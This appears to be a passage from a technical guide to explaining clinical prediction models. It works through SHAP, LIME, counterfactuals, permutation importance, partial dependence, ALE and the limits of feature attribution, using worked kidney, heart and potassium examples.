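- **Path-dependent TreeSHAP** needs no reference group. Where the tree splits on an absent predictor, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training patients who went each way. This approximates conditional SHAP.

According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), the path-dependent version is the more widely used of the two because it is efficient, although it can give different explanations for equivalent trees. The kidney example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that of 100 training patients, 60 have neither risk factor, 20 take only the drug, 10 have only a high creatinine and 10 have both. Their average predicted risk is 10.5%. Two trees can produce the same four predictions, one that splits on creatinine first and one that splits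 on the drug first. For the patient with both risk factors, the results are:

| Calculation | Creatinine | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP (either tree) | 18.0 | 11.5 |
| Conditional SHAP (either tree) | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Path-dependent, creatinine split first | 20.5 | 9.0 |
| Path-dependent, drug split first | 16.0 | 13.5 |

Each of the four rows sums to 29.5 points, so checking completeness cannot detect the problem. The path-dependent results differ even though the trees would predict the same risk for any given patient.

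The version shown in a published plot may depend on the software release. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues described path-dependent values as the default, but later that year Janzing and colleagues noted that the default had changed. The speed advantage of the path-dependent version is shrinking. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a method that counts how many reference patients follow each pattern of branches and handles each pattern once, instead of comparing every patient with every reference patient. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends this work to deep trees.

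For other types of model, analysts usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. One method switches the predictors from reference values to the patient's one at a time, in many random orders, and averages the change in the output for each predictor. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead draws random sets of predictors and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. It gives the most weight to sets with very few or nearly all of the predictors. With these weights, the regression coefficients approach the Shapley values as the number of sets grows.

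Sampling works with any model but is slow, and its results vary from run to run. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for their kidney disease data with 333 predictors and 10,745 visits, sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to compute accurate values and more than three years for interaction values. Pairing each random set of predictors with its complement, the predictors it leaves out, improves the estimates with little extra computation. In Chen and colleagues' 2022 comparison, KernelSHAP with such pairs approached the exact values fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 predictors. With 280 predictors, methods that draw more samples for the predictors with the most variable contributions did better.

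### Reading a waterfall or force plot

A waterfall plot starts at the reference prediction, which the SHAP software labels E[f(X)], and adds one bar for each predictor until it reaches the patient's prediction, f(x). By convention, red bars raise the output and blue bars lower it. A force plot places the same bars end to end on a single line, with the red and blue bars meeting at the patient's prediction. The bars are usually sorted by size, so their order does not show the sequence of events for the patient.

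Padmanabhan and colleagues used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the risk of patient 22 in a public heart disease dataset. In their waterfall plot for this patient, the type of chest pain contributes −0.15 and the slope of the ST segment, a part of the electrocardiogram, contributes +0.14. All the bars sum to −0.19, which means the predicted risk is 19 percentage points below average. The researchers describe it as about 36% below average, a relative difference that implies an average near 53% and a prediction near 34%. The chest pain bar also stands for percentage points, so −0.15 means 15 points and not 15% of the patient's risk.

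Many plots use log-odds instead of probabilities, because boosted trees usually add up log-odds. If the reference value is below 0 or above 1, the plot can't be showing probabilities. In log-odds, the reference risk of 5% in the kidney example is −2.94 and the patient's 40% is −0.41. Creatinine contributes 1.50 and the drug 1.04.

Raising e to the power of each number gives the factor by which that predictor multiplies the odds, about 4.5 for creatinine and 2.8 for the drug. Together, they turn the reference odds of 1 to 19 into 2 to 3, which is the patient's 40% risk. The creatinine bar alone can't be converted into percentage points, because its effect depends on the starting risk. Added to the reference, its 1.50 raises the risk from 5% to 19%, or 14 points. Added after the drug's bar, it raises the risk from 13% to 40%, or 27 points. If percentage points are needed, it is better to have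 the software attribute the probability from the start, which gives the 20 points calculated earlier. With more than two predictors, even their ranking can differ between the log-odds and probability scales.

Log-odds have an advantage for developers. A logistic regression without interaction terms has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so each marginal attribution is simply

φᵢ = bᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ in the reference group)

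Suppose the coefficient for diabetes is 0.69 and 20% of the reference group have diabetes. A patient with diabetes gets +0.55 and a patient without it gets −0.14. The second patient's bar is blue only because the patient lacks a risk factor that a fifth of the group have, not because the patient has some protective factor.

### LIME, step by step

LIME replaces the model with a linear formula that needs to be accurate only near one patient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. For tabular data it works as follows:

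1. Generate thousands of artificial patients by randomly changing the real patient's values.
2. Run the model on each of them and record the outputs.
3. Give each artificial patient a weight that falls with distance from the real one.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted outputs, using only a few predictors.
5. Report the coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

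Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for artificial patient z, π(z) is the weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of predictors in the formula. A common weight is π(z) = exp(−distance² / width²). The kernel width determines what counts as close. At a distance of 1, the weight is 0.37 if the width is 1 and 0.89 if the width is 3.

No rule of medicine or statistics fixes the right width, and the choice can reverse the explanation. Suppose a model's predicted risk of kidney injury depends on systolic blood pressure like this:

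| Blood pressure (mmHg) | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 40% | 20% | 10% | 12% | 16% | 20% | 24% |

The patient's pressure is 140. To keep the arithmetic simple, we weight all points within a chosen range equally and ignore the rest. A line through the points from 120 to 160 rises by 1.5 percentage points for every 10 mmHg. A line through all seven points falls by 0.75 percentage points for every 10 mmHg, because the risk at 80 is very high. LIME would therefore show higher pressure raising this patient's risk with the narrow range and lowering it with the wide range.

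*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that such reversals can occur. At very small widths, all the coefficients shrink towards zero. At large widths, every artificial patient counts about equally, so the explanation is hardly local, and the software's default width can be large enough to cause this. The paper still advises large widths because the coefficients are more stable there. An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that some widths can give a coefficient of zero to a predictor that matters to the model. It recommends not taking the exact size of the coefficients too seriously.

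Random sampling adds a second source of variation, because two runs with different random numbers use different artificial patients and can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this among several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Larger samples reduce this variation, but the results still depend on the width. Analysts should therefore repeat the calculation with several widths and several seeds (the starting values of the random number generator) and keep only the findings that persist. The artificial patients can also be medically impossible, as in marginal SHAP, because LIME changes each predictor independently.

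Padmanabhan and colleagues also applied LIME to patient 22. The flat ST slope again raised the predicted risk (+0.19), but chest pain type, the largest negative contribution under SHAP, had a coefficient of only −0.02. LIME's largest negative coefficient was for the absence of chest pain during exercise (−0.13). The two methods can differ without either being wrong, because SHAP compared the patient with the dataset average, whereas LIME described how the model behaves around the patient. LIME's coefficients do not sum to the difference between the patient's prediction and a reference value, so there is no simple check that the list is complete.

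LIME's explanations can also differ between models. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) used data from 1,500 UK Biobank participants to train four types of model to identify people who had had a heart attack from ten predictors. The models were about equally accurate. For one participant, LIME listed alcohol consumption as evidence for a heart attack in two of the models and as evidence against it in the other two. Salih and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution about LIME, but the models may have used alcohol differently. Either way, it would be unwise to tell this participant anything about alcohol based on one model's explanation.

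### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation begins with a different output and works backwards to the inputs. Suppose the hospital's system sends an alert when the predicted risk of kidney injury exceeds 20%. The patient with a high creatinine and the toxic drug has a risk of 40%, and the question is what would have prevented the alert. The software searches for an altered patient x′ as follows:

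minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 20% and x′ being medically possible

1. Set the target output, in this case a risk of 20% or less.
2. Decide which predictors may change, in which direction and by how much.
3. Choose a measure of distance, for example the number of changed predictors or the total change in standard deviations.
4. Try altered inputs, run the model on each, and keep those that reach the target with the least change.

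Here, either of two changes is an answer on its own. Without the drug the risk would be 15%, and with a normal creatinine it would be 10%. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar point out in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that counterfactuals are usually not unique and that users learn more about the model from seeing several. If the software showed only the creatinine answer, the user might wrongly conclude that the drug made no difference.

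The counterfactual depends on the target risk as much as on the distance. If the alert threshold were 12%, stopping the drug would no longer bring the predicted risk below it. If the drug is the only predictor allowed to change, no counterfactual exists, and the software should report this instead of silently relaxing the limits.

Without constraints, the search may propose that a patient become ten years younger. Imrie and colleagues say that a counterfactual should be a plausible case and should change as few predictors as possible. For clinical data, this calls for at least the following:

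- **Fixed facts.** Age, past operations and genetic findings stay as they are.
- **Possible ranges.** Each laboratory value stays within limits that occur in living patients, and preferably in patients like this one.
- **Linked values.** If weight changes, body mass index changes with it. If creatinine changes, so does the filtration rate calculated from it.
- **Available actions.** If the aim is to find something to do, only predictors that someone can change directly may vary. A doctor can stop a drug but cannot simply set creatinine to normal.
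- **Safety.** The search must not remove a treatment that the patient needs, such as insulin, merely because this lowers the output.

The software can enforce the first three constraints with rules or by comparing x′ with real patients, but the last two need clinical judgement. Even a counterfactual that meets all five shows only how the model's prediction would change, not how the patient would respond. In this example, the search changed the drug but left creatinine as it was. If stopping the drug also lowered creatinine over the following days, the patient's next predicted risk could be well below 15%.

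Anyone can check a counterfactual by entering the altered values into the model, which is a clear advantage over the attribution methods. The numbers from SHAP and LIME mean little unless the reader knows the reference (for SHAP) or the kernel width (for LIME).

### Choosing among the three methods

| Question about the model | Method | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this patient's risk higher or lower than that of a particular group? | SHAP | Reference group, marginal or conditional version, probability or log-odds |
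| How does the output respond to changes around this patient's values? | LIME | Kernel width, number of artificial patients, random seeds |
| What would bring the output across a threshold? | Counterfactual explanation | Threshold, which predictors may change, measure of distance |

Interventional TreeSHAP should be the first choice for models built from trees, because it gives exact marginal values for a reference group that the analyst chooses. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest LIME when SHAP would take too long to compute, but this is rarely a problem for these models with TreeSHAP. LIME is more useful for other kinds of model, if its linear formula closely reproduces the model's outputs for the artificial patients near the real one. If it does not, the analyst should discard the coefficients, because the model does not follow that formula.

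Sometimes none of the three is necessary. A pharmacist who wants to know how stopping one drug would change the predicted risk can rerun the model without the drug and see the risk fall from 40% to 15%. A counterfactual search is worth the effort only if nobody knows which change to try.

A reader can interpret the result of any method only if its settings are reported too. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, including the exact output being explained, the reference, the treatment of absent predictors and the random seeds. One line beneath a waterfall plot can cover the essentials: "Marginal SHAP values in percentage points, compared with 500 randomly chosen adult inpatients of this hospital."

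## Summarising predictors across a group of patients

Developers and reviewers often want to know which predictors a model relies on most overall, and how the predicted risk changes with each. Four kinds of summary are common, and they measure different things.

| Summary | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Loss of performance after shuffling a predictor's values |
| Partial dependence and individual curves | Predicted risk when everyone receives the same value of a predictor |
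| Accumulated local effects | Small changes in predicted risk, each measured in patients who already have similar values |
| Mean absolute SHAP | Average size of a predictor's attribution |

### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works with any model. The analyst measures the model's performance, shuffles one predictor so that each patient receives another patient's value, and measures the performance again:

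importance of predictor j = (1/N) Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ*)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here N is the number of patients, yᵢ is the outcome of patient i, xᵢ* is that patient's data after the shuffle, and L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. The model stays the same throughout. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports changes in recall, the share of true cases that a model detects, for a neural network that predicts heart attacks. Shuffling age reduced recall by 0.105, and shuffling smoking status reduced it by 0.015. If recall had been 0.80 before the shuffle, shuffling age would have reduced it to about 0.70.

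These losses need not add up to the model's total performance. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an abstract example that can be adapted to medicine. Suppose a disease occurs in everyone who carries exactly one of two gene variants and in no one else, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. A model that applies this rule is always right. Shuffling either variant reduces its accuracy to 50%, so the two losses sum to 100 percentage points, although guessing would lower accuracy by only 50. Neither variant is associated with the disease on its own, so high importance does not prove that a predictor and the outcome are associated.

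Ewald and colleagues advise analysts to use test data, because predictors that are pure noise can seem important in the data used to train the model. Tree software also has a built-in "feature importance", which adds up how much each predictor's splits improved the separation of outcomes during training. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that this is the more common measure for tree models. A chart titled "feature importance" could therefore show either measure.

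### Partial dependence and individual curves

An importance score does not show whether higher values of a predictor raise or lower the risk. A partial dependence plot does. The analyst gives every patient the same value v of predictor j, leaves their other data alone, and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with predictor j set to v)

Individual conditional expectation curves, or individual curves for short, come from the same calculation without the averaging, so there is one line per patient.

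The kidney model from the previous section shows why the individual lines matter. Of its 100 training patients, 80 have normal creatinine and 20 have high creatinine. Their average predicted risk would be 7% if none of them took the toxic drug and 16% if all of them did, so the partial dependence plot shows an increase of 9 percentage points. But the individual lines rise by 5 points for patients with normal creatinine and by 25 points for those with high creatinine, so no patient has an increase of 9. Few researchers plot individual lines. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviewed 76 studies that explained models built on health records, and only three used them.

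### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence can create impossible patients, as marginal SHAP does. For example, if the hospital never gives the drug to patients with high creatinine, the plot still includes the model's prediction of a 40% risk for that combination, which is only a guess. Another example, from Caterson and colleagues, is a person who is two metres tall and weighs 40 kg.

One way to avoid such cases is to average the predictions only over patients who really have each value. Apley explains the flaw in this approach in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016). Heavier patients are also more likely to have diabetes, so a curve for weight would include the effect of diabetes. The paper's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), uses differences within the same patient:

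1. Divide the predictor's range into intervals, for example 60 to 80 kg and 80 to 100 kg.
2. For each patient in an interval, run the model with the interval's upper limit and with its lower limit, leaving the other predictors as they are, and subtract.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the curve so that its mean over all patients is zero.

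ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σ [ f(xᵢ with j at the upper limit) − f(xᵢ with j at the lower limit) ] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the inner sum over the nₖ patients in interval k. If the average difference is 1 point in the first interval and 3 points in the second, the curve is 4 points higher at 100 kg than at 60 kg. The calculation changes no patient's weight by more than 20 kg, and diabetes cancels out of each difference unless it interacts with weight.

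The curve combines differences from different patients, so it does not show what the model would predict for one person whose weight rose from 60 to 100 kg. Very narrow intervals contain few patients and make the curve noisy. The method also requires the predictor's values to have an order, which blood groups, for example, do not have.

### Mean absolute SHAP and the beeswarm plot

Averaging the sizes of the patients' SHAP values gives a score for each predictor:

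mean absolute SHAP of predictor j = (1/N) Σ |φᵢⱼ|

Here φᵢⱼ is the attribution of predictor j for patient i. The bars denote the absolute value, which keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling. The score measures how much a predictor changes the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Unlike permutation importance, it does not use the patients' outcomes.

A beeswarm plot shows the individual values behind the score. Each predictor has a row, with one dot per patient. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's value of the predictor is high or low. If the dots for high creatinine are all on the right, the model associates high creatinine with higher risk. A wide spread among dots of the same colour suggests an interaction, because the same value has different effects in different patients.

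### A decisive finding that ranks low

Suppose a model starts from a risk of 5% and adds the effects of two independent findings. One is present in 2% of patients and adds 30 percentage points. The other is present in half of them and adds 4. With the average patient as the reference, the SHAP value of the rare finding is 30 × 0.98 = 29.4 points in patients who have it and −0.6 in those who do not. The averages are:

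rare finding: 0.02 × 29.4 + 0.98 × 0.6 ≈ 1.2

common finding: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0

The rare finding ranks lower than the common one, even though it can raise a patient's risk from 5% to 35% and the common one never adds more than 4 percentage points. A beeswarm plot would show the rare finding as a few dots far to the right, but these plots usually include only the top 10 or 20 predictors, so it may not appear.

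*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) suggests comparing several summaries of the same SHAP values. The table applies these summaries to this example and adds permutation importance, assuming the model is well calibrated.

| Summary | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Range, from lowest to highest SHAP value | 30 points | 4 points |
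| Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile | 0 points | 4 points |
| Share of patients in whom it has the larger SHAP value, ignoring sign | 2% | 98% |
| Permutation importance, mean squared error | 0.0035 | 0.0008 |
| Permutation importance, accuracy with a 50% cut-off | 0 | 0 |

Permutation importance with squared error reverses the SHAP ranking. For an additive model, this permutation importance equals 2 × effect² × p(1 − p), where p is the share of patients with the finding, while mean absolute SHAP equals 2 × effect × p(1 − p). Squaring the effect gives large effects more weight. With accuracy instead of squared error, both findings score zero, because no patient's predicted risk exceeds 39% and shuffling never moves anyone across the 50% cut-off.

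Okeson and colleagues showed such alternative rankings to seven developers. Five used disagreements between the rankings to look for problems or learn about the model. The developers also became less sure that they understood it, as the researchers had hoped, and worried about the extra time.

### What correlation does to the results

Suppose a model adds 10 percentage points of risk for each standard deviation increase in a kidney marker. The developers then include a near-copy of the marker from a second laboratory, and training splits the effect so that each version adds 5 points. The importance scores change even though the predictions stay almost the same. The table gives permutation importance in squared percentage points, calculated on the assumption that the predictors are normally distributed.

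| | Single marker | Each near-copy | Near-copies as a group | Unrelated predictor, 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 200 | 50 | 200 | 98 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.6 |

Shuffling one copy of the marker reduces the model's performance only slightly because the other copy still carries most of the information. The unrelated predictor now ranks above both copies, although the model relies more on the marker. The split between copies also need not be even. LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, may keep one and drop the other.

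Correlation between predictors can also make them seem more important than they are. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) ran 50 simulations, each with 2,000 cases and ten predictors. Five predictors had equal true effects, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a predictor with a 20% larger effect. Linear regression ranked the predictors correctly.

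Hooker and Mentch attribute the error to combinations of values that no real patient could have. If a model includes sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling the pregnancy values produces pregnant men. The model's strange outputs for these patients count as lost performance, which raises the predictor's score.

A predictor can even score highly while contributing almost nothing to the model's actual predictions. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where x₂ was almost identical to x₁ and neither was related to the outcome. The term was close to zero for every unshuffled case, but shuffling either predictor alone made it large, so both appeared to matter.

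### Remedies for correlated predictors

| Remedy | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle or add up a group of related predictors | How much does the model rely on this kind of information? | Someone has to choose the groups |
| Shuffle only among similar patients | Does the model use something in this predictor that the others lack? | Near-copies all score close to zero |
| Remove the predictor and retrain | Could developers do without this measurement? | Describes a new model |
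| Accumulated local effects | How does the output change with this predictor, for realistic patients? | Gives a curve, not a ranking |

Grouping is usually the best choice for describing a finished model, as the kidney marker shows. Analysts should choose the groups by clinical meaning or correlation before seeing the results. For SHAP, they should add up the group's signed values within each patient before taking the absolute value. Otherwise, two predictors that cancel each other, like those in the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, would look like an important group. Shuffling a group as a block can still create impossible patients if the group is correlated with predictors outside it.

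Restricted shuffling addresses that problem. The usual method predicts each patient's value of a predictor from the other predictors, shuffles the prediction errors between patients and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that some of the new values can still be unrealistic. Their version converts every predictor to a normal distribution before shuffling and converts it back afterwards. In an example with a correlation of 0.95, this kept the new points among the real ones. They prove that the new data have the same distribution as the old if the Gaussian copula, a model of the correlations, is correct. They also derive importance scores from ALE for analysts who need a ranking.

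Restricted shuffling and retraining suit decisions about which measurements to take. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants to know whether a biomarker is necessary for the best possible predictions. If another available predictor is a near-copy of the biomarker, the biomarker is unnecessary, even if the current model relies on it heavily.

### Disagreement on real health records

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced the term "disagreement problem" for conflicting explanations of single predictions. Rankings of predictors across a group of patients also conflict. In *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues (2022) used the records of 289,082 Dutch patients aged 60 or older who had visited a general practitioner. They trained a logistic regression with 50 predictors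 to estimate the risk of death within 90 days, and its AUROC was 0.78. They ranked the predictors by coefficient, permutation importance and SHAP.

The top-five lists by coefficient, permutation importance and SHAP contained nine different predictors, and only two appeared in all three. Recent use of goserelin, a drug for prostate cancer, ranked 45th by coefficient, 27th by permutation importance and 4th by SHAP. The model was a plain regression, so its complexity did not cause the rankings to differ.

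Two design choices probably added to the disagreement. Markus and colleagues measured permutation importance as loss of accuracy, but only 1.9% of the patients died. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be 98.1% accurate, so shuffling most predictors could hardly change the accuracy. They also computed SHAP for a sample of only 1,000 patients, in which a diagnosis that affects one patient in 1,000 would appear about once.

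*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) found a similar conflict in British primary care records. For a LASSO model of older patients' risk of hospital admission, drug codes dominated the permutation ranking, which used squared error, while age came first by a wide margin under SHAP. If the drugs are uncommon and have large coefficients, this is the same reversal as in the example of the rare and common findings.

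Both rankings may be correct, each for a different question, so the conflict is no reason to discard either. But analysts may simply pick the one that looks right. Ewald and colleagues report that practitioners choosing between methods relied mostly on superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the result matched their intuition.

### Instability when developers refit the model

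A ranking can also change because the model changes. Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps (2022), in *Why predicting risk can't identify 'risk factors'*, trained 457 LASSO models for nine outcomes, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis. For each outcome, they varied the database (seven in total, from the United States, Germany and Japan) and the definitions of the patient group and the outcome.

The study measured agreement between models with an index that is 1 if all models for an outcome select the same variables and about 0 if they overlap no more than expected by chance. The highest value for any outcome was 0.18, or 0.44 when only the 10 or 25 variables with the largest coefficients were compared. Most of the differences among these top variables came from the choice of database.

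The signs of the coefficients were also unstable. Among variables that appeared in at least three models for an outcome, the share that always had the same sign ranged from 27% to 54% across outcomes. It was lowest for the most common type of stroke, where nearly three quarters of these variables raised the predicted risk in some models and lowered it in others. Yet the models' average AUROC was only slightly lower in new databases than in their own, so stable performance does not imply that the explanation is stable.

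This study did not test what happens when developers refit a model to the same data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) comes closer, with an ensemble of models trained on random resamples of data from the Framingham Heart Study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the top two predictors by SHAP in one model but ranked near the bottom in some others.

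Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. If two predictors are near-copies, two equally accurate models trained with different random seeds may each rely mainly on a different one. A single ranking for both models must then be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend training about 25 models with different seeds, averaging the mean absolute SHAP values, and reporting a tie if the difference between two predictors is small compared with its variation across models.

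The average ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so researchers need it to compare studies. A hospital that runs one fixed model needs that model's own ranking, which is valid until someone retrains the model.

### What to record with a summary

A summary can be checked or compared only if these choices accompany it:

- The cohort, meaning which patients the analyst used and whether they were test patients. If 5% of patients had the rare finding instead of 2%, its mean absolute SHAP would be about 2.9 and it would rank first, with no change to the model.
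- The outcome scale. An increase in risk from 1% to 2% is 1 percentage point but 0.70 in log-odds, whereas an increase from 40% to 50% is 10 points but only 0.41. Log-odds therefore favour predictors that matter mainly in low-risk patients.
- The performance measure, for permutation importance, and the cut-off if it has one.
- The grouping of related predictors, and how the analyst chose the groups.
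- Uncertainty intervals, and what they cover. Repeated shuffling shows only the randomness of the shuffle. Resampling the test patients adds the uncertainty from a limited sample, and refitting the model adds the instability of training.

*Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, a study of patients recovering from fracture surgery, shows one way to report how much predictor rankings vary. The researchers split the patients into training and test groups 50 times, refitted the model each time and computed SHAP values only for the test patients. For each predictor, they recorded the average rank, the standard deviation of the rank and how often it was in the top five.

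### When a summary helps and when it misleads

Summaries are good at exposing gross errors. One of the developers interviewed by Okeson and colleagues checked diastolic blood pressure, a high-ranking predictor, and found a group of patients with values below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person. The values were probably missing or wrongly entered.

A ranking can also reveal leakage, where a predictor contains information that would not yet exist when the prediction is made. If a request for dialysis is the top predictor of kidney injury, the developers have probably included records from after the injury.

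The ranking also makes it easy to spot when a model depends heavily on something other than the patient's health. Missing ethnicity data was among the leading predictors in the permutation ranking of the British hospital admission model. It may reflect how often patients see their doctor, and its meaning could change once a practice completes its records. A low rank is weaker evidence that a model doesn't depend on a predictor, because a shortcut that affects 2% of patients can rank as low as the rare finding did, and nearly identical predictors can lower each other's ranks.

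The most common misuse is to read the ranking as a list of risk factors. Caterson and colleagues found that most of the 76 studies emphasised causal reasoning, which a prediction model does not support. The list is unreliable even if "risk factor" means only a variable associated with the outcome, because LASSO leaves out variables correlated with those it keeps, and another database may produce a different list. Markus and colleagues recommend finding risk factors by testing each variable's association with the outcome separately, or by checking which variables persist across settings.

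## Testing what attributions say about the model

People often use attributions to guess how the model would respond if an input changed, but they are an unreliable guide to this. A predictor with an attribution near zero may still make a large difference, and lowering a predictor with a large positive attribution may not lower the predicted risk. A mathematical proof shows that attributions from SHAP and similar methods cannot, on their own, guarantee a better answer than guessing.

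### A zero that hides a response

Suppose a model estimates the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from the patient's blood potassium and nothing else. Low and high potassium both raise the predicted risk:

| Potassium (mmol/L) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the cohort | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Predicted risk | 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The cohort's average predicted risk is 0.1 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 20%. A patient with a potassium level of 5 also has a predicted risk of 20%, so with the cohort as the reference, potassium gets a SHAP value of zero. Yet this patient's predicted risk would be 10 percentage points lower at a level of 4 and 20 points higher at a level of 6.

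The sign of an attribution also doesn't show whether raising or lowering a predictor would reduce the predicted risk. Potassium gets +20 for a patient at 6 and +10 for a patient at 3, but the predicted risk would fall with less potassium in the first patient and with slightly more in the second. All these values are correct, but they compare each prediction with the cohort's average and don't measure what happens when potassium changes.

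### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem affects every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness** is the property met earlier: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference.
- **Linearity** concerns models that add up a separate function of each predictor, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … In such a model, each predictor must get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

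For these additive models, the two properties together leave only one possible attribution:

φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ in the reference group

The formula uses the function's value for this patient and its average over the group, but not its slope or its values at inputs close to the patient's. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from a reference input to the patient's. Other papers sometimes misreport the result. Caraker and colleagues, for example, cite it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

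The theorems treat the user's question as a diagnostic test. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's output responds to potassium between 4 and 6. The auditor can see the attributions but cannot run the model. Sensitivity is the probability that the auditor answers yes when the model responds, and specificity is the probability that the auditor answers no when it doesn't. Both are worst-case values: sensitivity is the lowest probability over all models that respond, and specificity is the lowest over all models that don't.

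An auditor who ignores the attributions and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. The theorems show that, whatever rule the auditor uses to turn attributions into an answer,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

This requires two assumptions:

- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include piecewise-linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. The output can then behave one way near the patient's value and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
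- The reference group must include patients outside the range that the question is about.

Three potassium models show why the result holds. The cohort is the same as before.

| Predicted risk at potassium | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | SHAP value at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Model C | 20% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 0 |

Between 4 and 6, the risk rises in model A, stays flat in model B and falls in model C. The auditor sees a zero for all three, so must answer yes with the same probability p for each. Sensitivity therefore cannot exceed p, because of model A, and specificity cannot exceed 1 − p, because of model B. The auditor also cannot tell a rising risk from a falling one, because model C gives the same zero as model A.

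One can build such models by choosing any behaviour between 4 and 6, then adjusting the risk at 3 until the cohort's average is 20%. The general proof uses the same method for other attribution values. Probabilities limit this adjustment in this small example, since only 10% of the cohort is at 3 and changing their risk can shift the average by at most 10 percentage points. Log-odds avoid this restriction because they have no upper or lower limit.

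Bilodeau and colleagues apply the argument to other common uses of attributions, such as checking whether a model relies on a spurious predictor or advising someone how to get a different output. In their experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did no better than random guessing at such tasks. The experiments matter because a worst-case theorem could rest on strange functions that no training procedure would produce.

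### What escapes the theorems

Linear models are an exception because a given change in a predictor always changes the prediction by the same amount. The average potassium in the cohort is 4.5 mmol/L. If a linear model gives potassium an attribution of +5 percentage points for a patient at 5 mmol/L, its coefficient must be 5 / (5 − 4.5) = 10 points per mmol/L, which determines how any change in potassium would affect the prediction. This calculation requires the cohort's average, and it fails for a patient at exactly 4.5 mmol/L, whose attribution is zero whatever the coefficient is.

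The theorems also concern only what attributions can guarantee by themselves. Someone who knows more about the model can conclude more. For example, if its developers forced the predicted risk to rise with creatinine, that constraint, rather than the attribution, guarantees the direction of the response. The theorems do not show how often a guess from a SHAP plot is wrong for the models that hospitals use.

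Decision trees' outputs change in jumps, so piecewise-linear functions do not literally describe them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) covers trees with a different test, under which an explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other patients, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Marginal SHAP passes this test for trees only if their depth is limited.

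The proof relies on the fact that one patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that match the patient exactly on at least one predictor. A very deep tree can put each of the other patients in a tiny leaf that contains no such inputs, so it can give them any predictions without changing the first patient's SHAP values. A tree at most K questions deep has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can't set those predictions freely.

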